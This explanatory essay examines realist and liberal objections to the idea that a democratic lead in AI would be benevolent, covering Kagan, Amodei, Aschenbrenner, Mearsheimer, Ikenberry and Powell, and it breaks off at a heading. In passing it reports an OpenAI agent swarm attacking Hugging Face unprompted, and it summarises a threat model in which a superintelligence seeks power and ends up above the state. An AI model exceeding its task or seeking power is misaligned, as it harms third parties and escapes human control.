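# Realist and critical objections to benevolent hegemony in AI

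## What the claim of benevolent hegemony says, and its AI version

Benevolent hegemony is the claim that a dominant state uses its power largely for the good of others as well as its own. American foreign policy writers popularized the phrase in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a military equal. Since 2024, some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) or advise governments about it have similarly argued that the United States or a coalition of democracies should gain a commanding lead in AI and use it for everyone's benefit. Their argument has the same structure as the older claim, so most of the objections that scholars of international relations have raised to that claim also apply here.

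Both versions start from what those scholars call anarchy, which here means the absence of a government above states rather than chaos. Nobody can make a state keep its promises or reliably rescue one that trusted the wrong neighbour. Anarchy creates the security dilemma. When a state buys missiles to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that it only wants protection, so they buy missiles too, and everyone ends up better armed but no safer.

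Realists explain what states do in terms of power and this insecurity. Liberals (in the academic sense, not the party sense) explain why states often cooperate anyway by pointing to trade, international institutions and democratic government at home. Critical theorists ask where the existing order came from and whom it serves, and explain why people who get little out of it so often accept it.

Hegemony means the dominance of one state over an international system, but writers use the word in two senses, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. Some mean superior power, and others mean leadership that the led accept. According to American Foreign Relations' *Post-Cold War Policy*, the ancient Greeks understood it as preponderant influence or authority, which fits either sense. American officials rarely use the word in public, and when Henry Kissinger did in 1968, puzzled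 reporters looked it up. Two related terms are more neutral. Unipolarity is a system with only one great power, which is how the world after 1991 is usually described. Primacy is a state's clear superiority over every rival, however it uses that superiority, so someone can accept that the United States has had primacy for decades and still deny that it has been benevolent.

### The claim as Kristol and Kagan made it

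The standard statement of the claim came from William Kristol, a conservative editor, and Robert Kagan, a historian and former State Department official. In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, Kristol and Kagan (1996) told a drifting Republican party that America's role should be "benevolent global hegemony". They defined a hegemon as a leader with preponderant influence and authority over all others in its domain. They noted that the presidents of Russia and China had just denounced "hegemonism" together, and thought Americans should take this as a compliment.

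Kristol and Kagan's evidence was a list of what the United States had done in the previous six months. The Seventh Fleet had helped deter China from attacking Taiwan, and about 35,000 troops in South Korea had helped deter an attack by the North. Another 20,000 were enforcing a peace agreement in the former Yugoslavia, and 100,000 were stationed in Western Europe as a token of commitment. The United States had also prevented a coup in Paraguay, mediated between Israel and Syria, and shaped other countries' policies through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Kristol and Kagan reasoned that the wider the gap between American forces and everyone else's, the less likely anyone was to challenge the United States. They therefore wanted to add $60 to $80 billion a year to a defence budget of about $260 billion.

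Kristol and Kagan argued that most major powers already welcomed American hegemony. They said that Europe and Japan supported American leadership when they might have competed with it, and that allies worried about the United States going home. Kristol and Kagan also quoted a Serbian politician, who explained Slobodan Milosevic's turn towards Washington by saying that American satellites do better than countries that are not satellites. The quotation is weaker evidence than they supposed, because it shows that countries benefit from being on the strong side, which would be equally true under a hegemon that nobody trusted.

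Americans were also largely the judges of what was good for others. Kristol and Kagan held that America's moral goals and national interests were almost always in harmony, and in the same passage they recommended policies towards Iran, Cuba and China meant ultimately to change their regimes.

Kagan (1998), in *The Benevolent Empire*, argued that for fifty years Americans had followed an enlightened self-interest that "comes dangerously close to resembling generosity", though he did not call them selfless. He cited American conduct as evidence. After 1945 the United States chose not to pursue empire, though it could have. It rebuilt the economies of Europe and Japan, which then became its competitors. It risked nuclear attack on its own cities to protect allies an ocean away, and it supplied more than 90 percent of the forces that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, though its share of the threatened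 interests was surely smaller. Following the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis, Kagan explained this conduct partly by the democratic habits of compromise and accommodation that Americans brought to their alliances, to the point where some historians think the British managed the Americans.

The other half of the essay is a comparison. American dominance was better than "all realistic alternatives", Kagan wrote, and to those who found the Americans arrogant he replied: compared with whom? He went through France, China, Germany, Japan, Russia and the old British Empire and found each of them worse, or likely to be. A world of several equal powers he rejected on the record of the eighteenth century, when great powers fought one another in almost every decade. (He put the first Concert of Europe in that century. Historians usually date the Concert from 1815, and the decades after 1815 were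 fairly quiet, so the example is weaker than he made it look.)

Kagan also conceded that the Soviet Union had disciplined Americans and made them see that generosity was in their interest, and by 1998 that discipline was gone. If he was right, the United States behaved well partly because it had a rival, and a hegemon by definition has no equal.

The claim persisted after the decade ended. *The Present Danger*, in The National Interest, described the task as turning the "unipolar moment", a phrase of the columnist Charles Krauthammer, into a unipolar era. In July 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, Kagan said in *American As Global Hegemon* that Americans had the job of convincing the rest of the world that their actions were "not purely selfish". His 2022 restatement relied on the idea of consent. According to *Robert Kagan's Selective Memory* (2022), a hostile review from the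 Quincy Institute, hegemony in that restatement involves willing submission and no domination. The reviewer took this to be a polite name for empire.

### The AI version

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and growth, but its section on peace and governance proposes an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in the benefits of AI to every country that backs its strategy. More and more states would accept, until even the worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American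 programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, and described the hoped-for result as an "eternal 1991", after the year in which unipolarity began. The strategy could be called lead-then-share, because the coalition would first win and then offer the others a settlement from that position.

A few months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, with a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". His argument is more military. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with technology a few decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army with very few losses. He argues that AI far beyond human ability could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of even a year or two might give a similar military advantage. This is close to what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead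 so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety, since a country that is well ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation.

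By early 2025 the idea had become company policy. After the Paris AI Action Summit that February, Anthropic's first demand was that democratic societies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries not use it for global military dominance. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, developed the argument through two scenarios that differ mainly in China's access to chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent but too little computing power, and that they keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If Washington closes these channels, the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and democracies could use that time to set the rules. The lead would attract partners, who would enlarge the market and the coalition and so help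 extend it, and Washington would gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. If Washington does not act, the paper expects Chinese models to stay within months of the American ones and cheap Chinese systems to spread through poorer countries.

The company has a commercial interest in nearly everything the paper recommends, from action against distillation to the export of American AI. That is a reason to check the paper's numbers against other sources, though it does not make the argument wrong.

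In June 2026 Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and share the economic benefits among themselves, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. The aim is to make membership as attractive as possible, "and the costs of remaining outside it clear". Countries less naturally aligned with the founders could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. A reader of The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described this as a wall of supply chains and export controls around like-minded states, which is fair but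 leaves out that other countries could join.

Three months later the emphasis had shifted. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He still wanted democracies to keep their lead, by a margin "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Bauschard's newsletter article *The Race to What?* (2026) explains that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. It quotes Amodei's reason, which is that Chinese projects that pulled ahead would be able to dominate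 democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The lead is therefore now also what allows democracies to be cautious, and using it to slow down reduces their advantage.

### What these authors fear from democracies themselves

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also recognise the dangers of power at home. Aschenbrenner wrote that he favours democracy partly because he does not know what the right values are and wants many different ones to survive. Amodei went further in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder also reports his worry that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes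 him naming AI companies, his own industry, as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

The June essay proposes responses to these fears. A drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, so Amodei wants courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee autonomous weapons, and wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use. He would stop the government from buying commercial data for mass surveillance. He also thinks anyone facing adverse government action should have AI at least as good as the government's. He doubts it is safe to entrust the technology fully to either governments or companies.

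Nearly all of these safeguards, however, protect citizens from their own state. Amodei says explicitly that there is a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries but none for using them against Americans, and The Decoder reports that he favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The coalition would require its members to renounce AI-powered repression, which is a real constraint, but again mainly on what governments do to their own people. These safeguards would give little protection to foreigners against whom the lead was used. Anthropic's *2028* paper hardly addresses the matter, since it treats repression as something authoritarian governments do.

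### Five premises

For a lead in AI to work out as benevolent hegemony, five things have to be true.

1. A lead can be won. Somebody has to pull ahead, and stay ahead long enough to use it. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models at least several months in front of the best Chinese ones, with some uncertainty, so the 12 to 24 months are a target. NDTV describes a gap that China has kept narrowing in spite of the controls. There is also the matter of what the lead is in, since, as Bauschard points out, one country can have the best model while the other has AI at work in more of its factories.

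2. The lead confers great power over others. Amodei's Marines and Aschenbrenner's Gulf War both depend on this. Bauschard objects that a better model does not produce drones by itself; somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the military units.

3. Democracy restrains conduct abroad. Kagan argued it from the early Cold War alliances. Anthropic relies on it when it says that responsibility for the rules of AI should rest with elected governments, because the people outside those countries did not elect them.

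4. Good intentions survive the gain in power. A government may sincerely mean to share while it is a few months ahead. It then has to go on meaning it, through several elections, when nobody can stop it from doing otherwise.

5. Others will believe this and go along. Allies have to join the coalition, undecided countries have to prefer it to cheap Chinese systems, and China has to accept the settlement. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* warns that a coalition loses democratic legitimacy when it writes rules in order to exclude, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, holds that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

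If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about one third ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). But they are not independent, and some make others less likely. The more power a lead confers, the harder it would be for the leader's good intentions to survive, and the less reason others have to count on them. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. A small lead is easier to trust, but these authors want a large one. The leader also cannot wait until it has won to make its promise believable, because under a security dilemma others respond to the attempt to win.

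### Less bad than what?

Many proponents hold only the weaker view that a democratic lead is less bad than an authoritarian one. Kagan said as much in 1998, and it is the plainest reading of Amodei's sentence about drones. Showing that the United States is selfish, or hypocritical about its own rules, does not refute this view. A realist who thinks that every hegemon serves itself can still prefer one with a free press and elections, and many small states near China or Russia seem to reason this way.

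The comparative claim requires less of its premises. Democracy only has to make a state gentler abroad than a dictatorship would be with the same AI, and good intentions can weaken somewhat as long as they do not disappear. The lead must still be winnable and must matter, and if the plan is to share from a position of strength, somebody must accept the offer.

Anyone making the claim also has to name the alternative, and the texts are less clear about this than they seem. Anthropic's *2028* paper calls its bad scenario "neck-and-neck", which means parity, and the case against parity is different from the case against Chinese dominance. *2028* does argue against parity, saying that a close race would press companies to skip safety work, make governments reluctant to regulate, and leave Beijing with better tools for hacking and repression. But someone could agree that a Chinese lead would be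 horrific without accepting that the United States must be two years ahead. Amodei's September essay adds a further possibility by listing global coordination among its steps, though he expects it to be hard to verify.

Pursuing a lead could itself provoke conflict. Bauschard writes that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out, and he cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Nobody knows how likely that is. Because of this risk, a person can think a democratic lead is the least bad outcome and still oppose racing for it, if the race makes a war over Taiwan more likely and the realistic alternative is rough parity under agreed limits.

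## The realist argument that hegemons serve themselves

Kagan admitted in 1998 that the Soviet Union had kept Americans disciplined, and realists start from much the same point. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who gave modern realism its standard form, held that rivals restrain a powerful state far more reliably than its own good character does. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had constrained each other for decades, and that after 1991 nobody constrained the United States. The American founders had refused to trust even their own government without checks and balances. Waltz called unbalanced power a potential danger to others "whoever wields it", and he saw no reason why it should be safer between states than inside one.

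Waltz's argument applies even to a hegemon that means well. He granted that the United States thinks of itself as acting for peace, justice and well-being, but he said that the powerful define these words to their own liking. He also thought that safety makes a state capricious. A threatened state has to attend to the threat, which keeps its policy steady enough for allies to rely on, while an unthreatened state can act on a whim. His example was the war in Bosnia, where the United States failed to respond until Senator Robert Dole moved to make the war an issue in the coming presidential election. In Waltz's reading, it then acted to keep its leading position in Europe. Kristol and Kagan counted the American troops in the former Yugoslavia among the benefits of hegemony. Both descriptions can be true, since the troops enforced the peace whatever the reason for sending them, but Bosnians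 could not have counted on their coming.

Even when a hegemon acts with restraint, other states cannot be sure how it will act later. Waltz therefore expected weaker states to arm themselves or form alliances until power was balanced again, though he could not say when that would happen and conceded that they had been slow to do so.

### From insecurity to dominance

Waltz thought that a state reaching for too much power would usually provoke the others to combine against it, so a sensible state would stop short. Scholars call this view defensive realism. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago drew a harsher conclusion, known as offensive realism, from nearly the same starting point. Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), makes five assumptions:

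1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some capacity to attack others.
3. No state can be sure that another will not use that capacity against it.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States think rationally about how to do so.

None of these is alarming alone, but together they produce the security dilemma, and Mearsheimer takes the reasoning further. A state cannot be sure what its neighbours intend, since even a friendly government may give way to a hostile one. It can try to increase its strength relative to theirs, and more strength is safer than less. It is safest when it has no serious rival nearby. So a state that wants only safety still has a reason to weaken its neighbours and dominate its region, and this is the tragedy of the title. Mearsheimer still holds this view. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) surveys 226 years of great power competition,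 and India's World quotes his explanation that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

The derivation omits a state's form of government. In *A Calculus of Power*, a review of the book, Gowan describes the states in such theories as "black boxes or billiard balls" whose domestic arrangements the analyst can ignore. If Mearsheimer is right, democracy does not restrain a state's conduct abroad where it matters most, because a democracy that stopped pursuing dominance on principle would risk its own survival.

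The step from "cannot be sure" to "must prepare for the worst" is doubtful. People live with much uncertainty about one another without trying to dominate their neighbors, and governments differ in how much uncertainty they will tolerate. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the theory a major advance but thought Mearsheimer was too pessimistic about how states behave.

Mearsheimer doubted that any state could dominate the whole world. Armies have difficulty crossing oceans, so he called the United States a hegemon only in the Western Hemisphere. He allowed one exception, a state with clear nuclear superiority over all others. The decisive strategic advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from AI would be something like that superiority, but the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can provide it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*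 (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI will neither let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike nor give it a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test such a plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep systems off the network or deliver its weapons some other way. If Fearon is right, even a huge lead in AI would not make it safe to invade China or Russia. Brazil and Indonesia, however, have no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion and would have to rely much more on the leading state's goodwill.

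Christopher Layne, another realist, argued in *The Peace of Illusions* (2006) that Washington would have had reasons to pursue dominance in Western Europe and East Asia in the 1940s even without a Soviet threat. In his account, it wanted open markets and congenial governments abroad because it believed that prosperity and freedom at home depended on them. On this account, the liberal language is sincere enough, and it describes the sort of world in which the United States does well.

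Barry Posen's *Restraint* (2014) called America's post-Cold War strategy "liberal hegemony", meaning primacy combined with spreading democracy and markets. Posen objected mainly to its results: it cost too much, provoked resistance and let allies neglect their own defence. In a 2018 essay he argued that Donald Trump had kept the primacy and dropped much of the liberalism. A government following a lead-then-share strategy in AI could similarly keep the lead and drop the sharing.

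### Who pays for order

One respectable economic argument for having a dominant state does not require that state to be benevolent. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s went so deep because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States could have but would not. Stabilizing it required a country to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, go on lending abroad in bad times, and supply cash in a panic.

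These services are close to what economists call public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they have paid. Everyone therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to provide them. A very large state, however, may benefit enough to come out ahead even after paying the full cost itself. Other scholars turned this idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and stable world economy needs a hegemon, whose self-interest leads it to provide these services.

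Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), pointed out that a state strong enough to provide a public good alone may also be strong enough to force other states to pay for it. The theory's more optimistic versions had assumed it would not force them to. He also argued that a small group of states could provide the good together after a hegemon declined, so order need not collapse when the hegemon declines.

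In an invented example, a public good costs 30 and yields benefits worth 100, of which the hegemon gets 40 and everyone else together gets 60.

| Arrangement | Hegemon's net gain | Everyone else's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The hegemon pays the whole cost | 40 − 30 = 10 | 60 |
| The hegemon provides the good and charges the others 40 | 40 − 30 + 40 = 50 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| All pay in proportion to their benefit | 40 − 12 = 28 | 60 − 18 = 42 |
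| The hegemon's benefit falls to 25, so it stops | 0 | 0 |

Providing the good yields a net gain of 70, and the hegemon's power affects only how that gain is divided. A hegemon that pays the whole cost looks generous because it keeps only 10 of the 70, but it pays because 10 is better than nothing. If the same state, with the same motives, could collect money from the others, it would keep 50. The others would still be 20 better off than without the good, so a coercive hegemon can truthfully tell them that they benefit from its leadership. They would gain more than twice as much if everyone paid a fair share.

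In the bottom row, a good worth 100 disappears because the one state able to supply it alone would lose 5 by doing so. This is the danger Kindleberger had in mind. Snidal's small group could still supply the good. If a second state gets 20 of the benefit, the pair together gain 45, which exceeds the cost of 30. Waltz's example of a hegemon that stopped supplying a good is the United States under the Bretton Woods system, in which other currencies had fixed rates against a dollar that foreign governments could exchange for gold. Richard Nixon ended the exchange for gold in 1971 because, according to Waltz, the system no longer served American interests.

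A hegemon that worries about its position has another reason to charge the others. If it pays the whole cost, they gain six times as much as it does, and some may become its rivals. Kagan's example of Europe and Japan suggests that the United States did not always reason this way, though it benefited from having strong allies against the Soviet Union.

### When the hegemon can shut others out

A calmer world economy helps even countries that contributed nothing to it. Advanced AI, by contrast, is what economists call a club good, because many can share it but its owners can mostly decide who gets it. A company can close a customer's account, and a government can refuse an export licence for chips. Models with published weights (the numbers that make them work) are an exception, since anyone can copy them.

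Suppose the good in the example is access to the leader's AI. A country that refuses to pay now gets nothing, so the leader can charge the others anything up to 60. It can also set a different price for each country, and can ask for votes, military bases or matching export controls as easily as money. The leader also loses less by carrying out a threat. A hegemon that stopped providing a public good would lose its own net gain of 10, but one that cuts a single country off from a club good keeps its own 40 and loses only what that country gave in return.

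Exclusion does have an advantage, because charging a fee can keep a service going that would otherwise end. The hegemon whose benefit fell to 25 would keep providing the service if it could collect as little as 5 from the others. Members of the club may well be better off than they would be with no AI leader.

Having another supplier protects poorer countries from a high price. If China offers a system that leaves a poorer country 3 better off, the United States has to offer at least 3 as well. The larger the American lead, the less such a rival offer is worth. The cheap Chinese AI that worries Anthropic therefore gives a country buying AI more bargaining power, though that country might have to accept Chinese conditions in exchange.

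Amodei's coalition is a club in this sense. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that let outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join partly because they might otherwise lose access to lucrative markets. The cartel could benefit members and nonmembers alike by reducing miscalculations between great powers. But a realist would expect the members to write standards that suited themselves.

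### Can others tell what a hegemon wants?

Defensive realists deny that anarchy by itself forces states to compete. Charles Glaser, in *Realists as Optimists* (1994), argued that cooperation is sometimes the best way for a state to look after itself. How a state should treat a rival depends on whether it believes the rival wants only to be safe or wants more than that, on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If defence is easier and the weapons do look different, a state can make itself safer through restraint, because its rival can see that it has not bought the means to attack.

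Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that to prove its motives are modest, a state must do something that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops. A Soviet leader planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted those soldiers, so the cut gave Western governments evidence of Soviet intentions that a speech about peace could not.

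If Glaser and Kydd are right, others could recognise a well-meaning hegemon, and Mearsheimer's third assumption is too strong. But their argument is harder to apply to AI. Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so checking on them would expose a state's military and economic secrets. A government cannot easily show that a new data centre is only for medicine. A signal of present motives also does little to solve the commitment problem.

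Some critics of realism reply that a hegemon often wants what everyone wants. Nobody benefits from a pandemic designed with AI, or from an AI system that its makers cannot control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Waltz himself gave an example of overlapping interests when he quoted a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership "but not on one of our own". Waltz thought it better for a hegemon to be far away than next door.

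Realists can accept all this, and Kindleberger's argument depends on it. They disagree with Kagan about what a hegemon does when its interests conflict with those of other states. His examples seldom settle the question, since rebuilding Western Europe was both kind and useful to the United States. Realists have a similar difficulty, because if helping and refusing to help both count as self-interest, nothing a state does could count against their theory. The table gives a version that evidence could refute. A self-serving hegemon should demand more in return when it gains the power to do so, and should stop providing when it no longer benefits on balance. A hegemon that repeatedly did neither would be evidence against realism.

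### What realists say about an AI lead

A realist can reject the word "benevolent" and still advise a government to get ahead in AI. On Mearsheimer's reasoning, the United States should want as large a lead as it can get, China should do what it can to prevent this, and neither should place much trust in the other's promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reason from similar premises in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that states compete to protect themselves and not from a desire for dominance, but that AI could still be used to dominate rivals. An American official could accept all of this and support a race without claiming to act for the benefit of the rest of the world.

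Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to the subject in 2018. *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity with the strong likelihood that AI will be used for war. Later writers cite the chapter for the point that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. Realist theory is about conduct under anarchy, so it would explain much less about how the winner would behave. Waltz's comparison with the American founders would then apply almost literally, since the winner would be something like a world government without a constitution.

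Other authors use realism to argue against racing. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), assume, as defensive realists do, that states act mainly to prevent threats to their survival. They note that advocates of a race give this same motive for the United States to race. But China can reason the same way about an American project, so a more convincing case for racing also gives a rival more reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that losing the race would be much less bad if AI does not bring a decisive strategic advantage. The fear of losing and the danger of racing therefore both depend on the assumption that AI will bring such an advantage.

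Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, replied to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* in the magazine with *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*. He complains that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma and that an "entente" of democracies recalls the alliances before 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war. He also objects that Amodei treats "autocratic" as though it meant "aggressive", when the word describes how a government treats its own people, not whether it will attack other countries.

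This is a fair criticism of the January essay, though less so of Amodei's September one, which at least proposes coordination with authoritarian governments. Robinson then calls China far more rational and trustworthy abroad than the United States, citing American wars and interventions since Vietnam. A realist would not draw that conclusion, because China had much less power to use far from home during most of that period, and its record is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with a decisive lead. Robinson's remedy, a stronger United Nations and American respect for international law, would also need powerful states to accept limits that realists expect them to evade.

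*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) explains how the security dilemma could work between Washington and Beijing. Analysts can count missiles and planes but not AI, and they often misjudge what it can do, so each side might enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. A weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may also attack while it still can.

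They are unsure how likely such an attack is. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway. An essay on an online forum, *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, concludes that AI that does what its makers intend would not greatly raise the probability of conflict, though it too assumes a hegemon and a challenger that both seek as much relative power as they can.

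The paper's title names three risks: war, the United States losing the race, and either side losing control of the AI it builds. On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues extend the realist argument to AI itself. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so an advanced AI might seek both, much as neorealists expect states to do. If one state's superintelligence replaced anarchy with hierarchy, the AI might end up at the top instead of the state.

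They object to each stage of Aschenbrenner's version of lead-then-share. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. Washington would also have to want such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals people intend. An American monopoly on superintelligence might even help a dictator take power in the United States. They add that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, though its public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme. Their warning that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing holds either way.

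They recommend that the United States work on AI safety, with China where possible and alone where not, and give the results away. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, Washington shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, for a similar reason. They also think that sharing would signal cooperative intentions. By Kydd's test it would be a poor signal, because a state bent on dominance would also want its rival's AI to stay under control and could share the same research. Sharing would usefully show China that the two countries have a common interest, but China would learn little about what the United States would do with a lead.

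## Whether a leading state can bind itself in advance

Liberals reply to the realists that a leading state may be unable to prove its good intentions, but it can limit in advance what it could do if those intentions changed. John Ikenberry (2000) developed the standard version of this argument in *After Victory* from the settlements that followed the great wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945.

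On Ikenberry's account, a state that wins a major war can use its new power to dominate the others, withdraw, or build a lasting order that the others accept. Weaker states are reluctant to accept such an order because they fear both domination and abandonment. The winner calms these fears through strategic restraint, which means accepting rules and joint institutions that limit how it uses its power. In exchange, the weaker states agree to an order that suits the winner. Ikenberry thinks the United States made this trade between 1944 and 1951, when it led the founding of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations and NATO. He compares the result to a constitution. A party can accept losing an election because the winners cannot use their victory to take everything for good, and institutions can similarly "limit the returns to power" between states.

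Ikenberry argues that democracies are best able to bind themselves in advance, partly because the institutions they build with one another are harder to leave. Their politics is also open, so foreign governments can watch a policy take shape and lobby against it. In 1994 James Fearon gave another reason, audience costs, which are the penalties leaders face at home for making a public commitment and then backing down. He expected these to be higher for democratic leaders, which would make their commitments easier to believe. But Fearon was writing about threats in a crisis, and voters who would punish a president for looking weak may not mind if one breaks a promise to a rival.

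Ikenberry's argument is weaker when applied to AI. In his account, the winner binds itself because it expects its power to decline, and rules written at its peak will keep benefiting it afterwards. A state with a lead of 12 to 24 months, like the one Anthropic hopes for, would have this motive, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would expect to keep that advantage and so have much less reason to bind itself.

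### Do institutions hold the strong?

Realists doubt that the insurance ever offered much protection. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Schweller praised the book as a first step but was sceptical of its central idea, that institutions can effectively limit a hegemon. *Institutionalized Disagreement*, his exchange the following year with the political scientists Robert Jervis and Henry Nau, discusses his dilemma: an institution that a strong state controls can bind only weaker states, and a strong state can ignore an institution it does not control. Schweller pointed out that since the Cold War the United States had rushed to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. He did not think a bound hegemon would act this way. Christopher Layne made a similar case in 2006, when he could also cite the invasion of Iraq, which the United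 States had launched without the Security Council's authorization.

Schweller then had to explain why America's allies had not combined against it. He answered that they trusted its benign intentions and that the institutions survived because of this trust. That is a large concession for a realist, and it supports Kagan more than Ikenberry. But trust gives the allies no protection if American intentions change.

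Jervis agreed that an institution will not stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought institutions mattered earlier, by shaping what governments want and what tools they have. Germany has no nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status decades ago, so no institution has to stop a German chancellor from using them in a crisis. This is a good argument, but the process is slow, and Jervis conceded that the United States can resist much of it because of its power and distance. If an AI lead arrives within a few years, new institutions will have little time to change what American leaders want.

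### Why a promise can fail even when everyone is honest

Robert Powell's article *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how two states can fight even when each knows exactly what the other wants and can do. A large, rapid shift in power can cause this by making the commitment problem acute. The rival knows that the rising state will soon be able to get a better settlement than the one it promises now.

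Suppose a rival could gain benefits worth 40 by fighting today, but only 5 once the leader has pulled ahead. The leader promises it 50. If the leader kept that promise, both would be better off than if they fought. But once ahead, the leader can give the rival only 5, and the rival can do nothing about it, so the rival prefers to fight now. The leader could solve the problem by giving it the 50 now, but in lead-then-share it can't, because most of what it is offering to share will exist only after it has won.

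*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) is the most thorough attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if it had the power. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but a government that merely believed the United States could gain one might start a war to prevent it. *The Manhattan Trap* describes how such a government might reason that a limited attack on data centres, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, might stay limited, whereas an American victory would be permanent.

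Patell and Guest identify two problems. The first is Powell's difficulty, which they call the power shift problem. How the United States behaves now, while others constrain it, may be weak evidence of how it would behave without constraints, and penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made enormously rich. The second is the type shift problem, which is that a state's aims can change. New people take office, and the same people may want more as more comes within reach. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's type, here its appetite for domination, stays fixed.

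### Four kinds of costly signal

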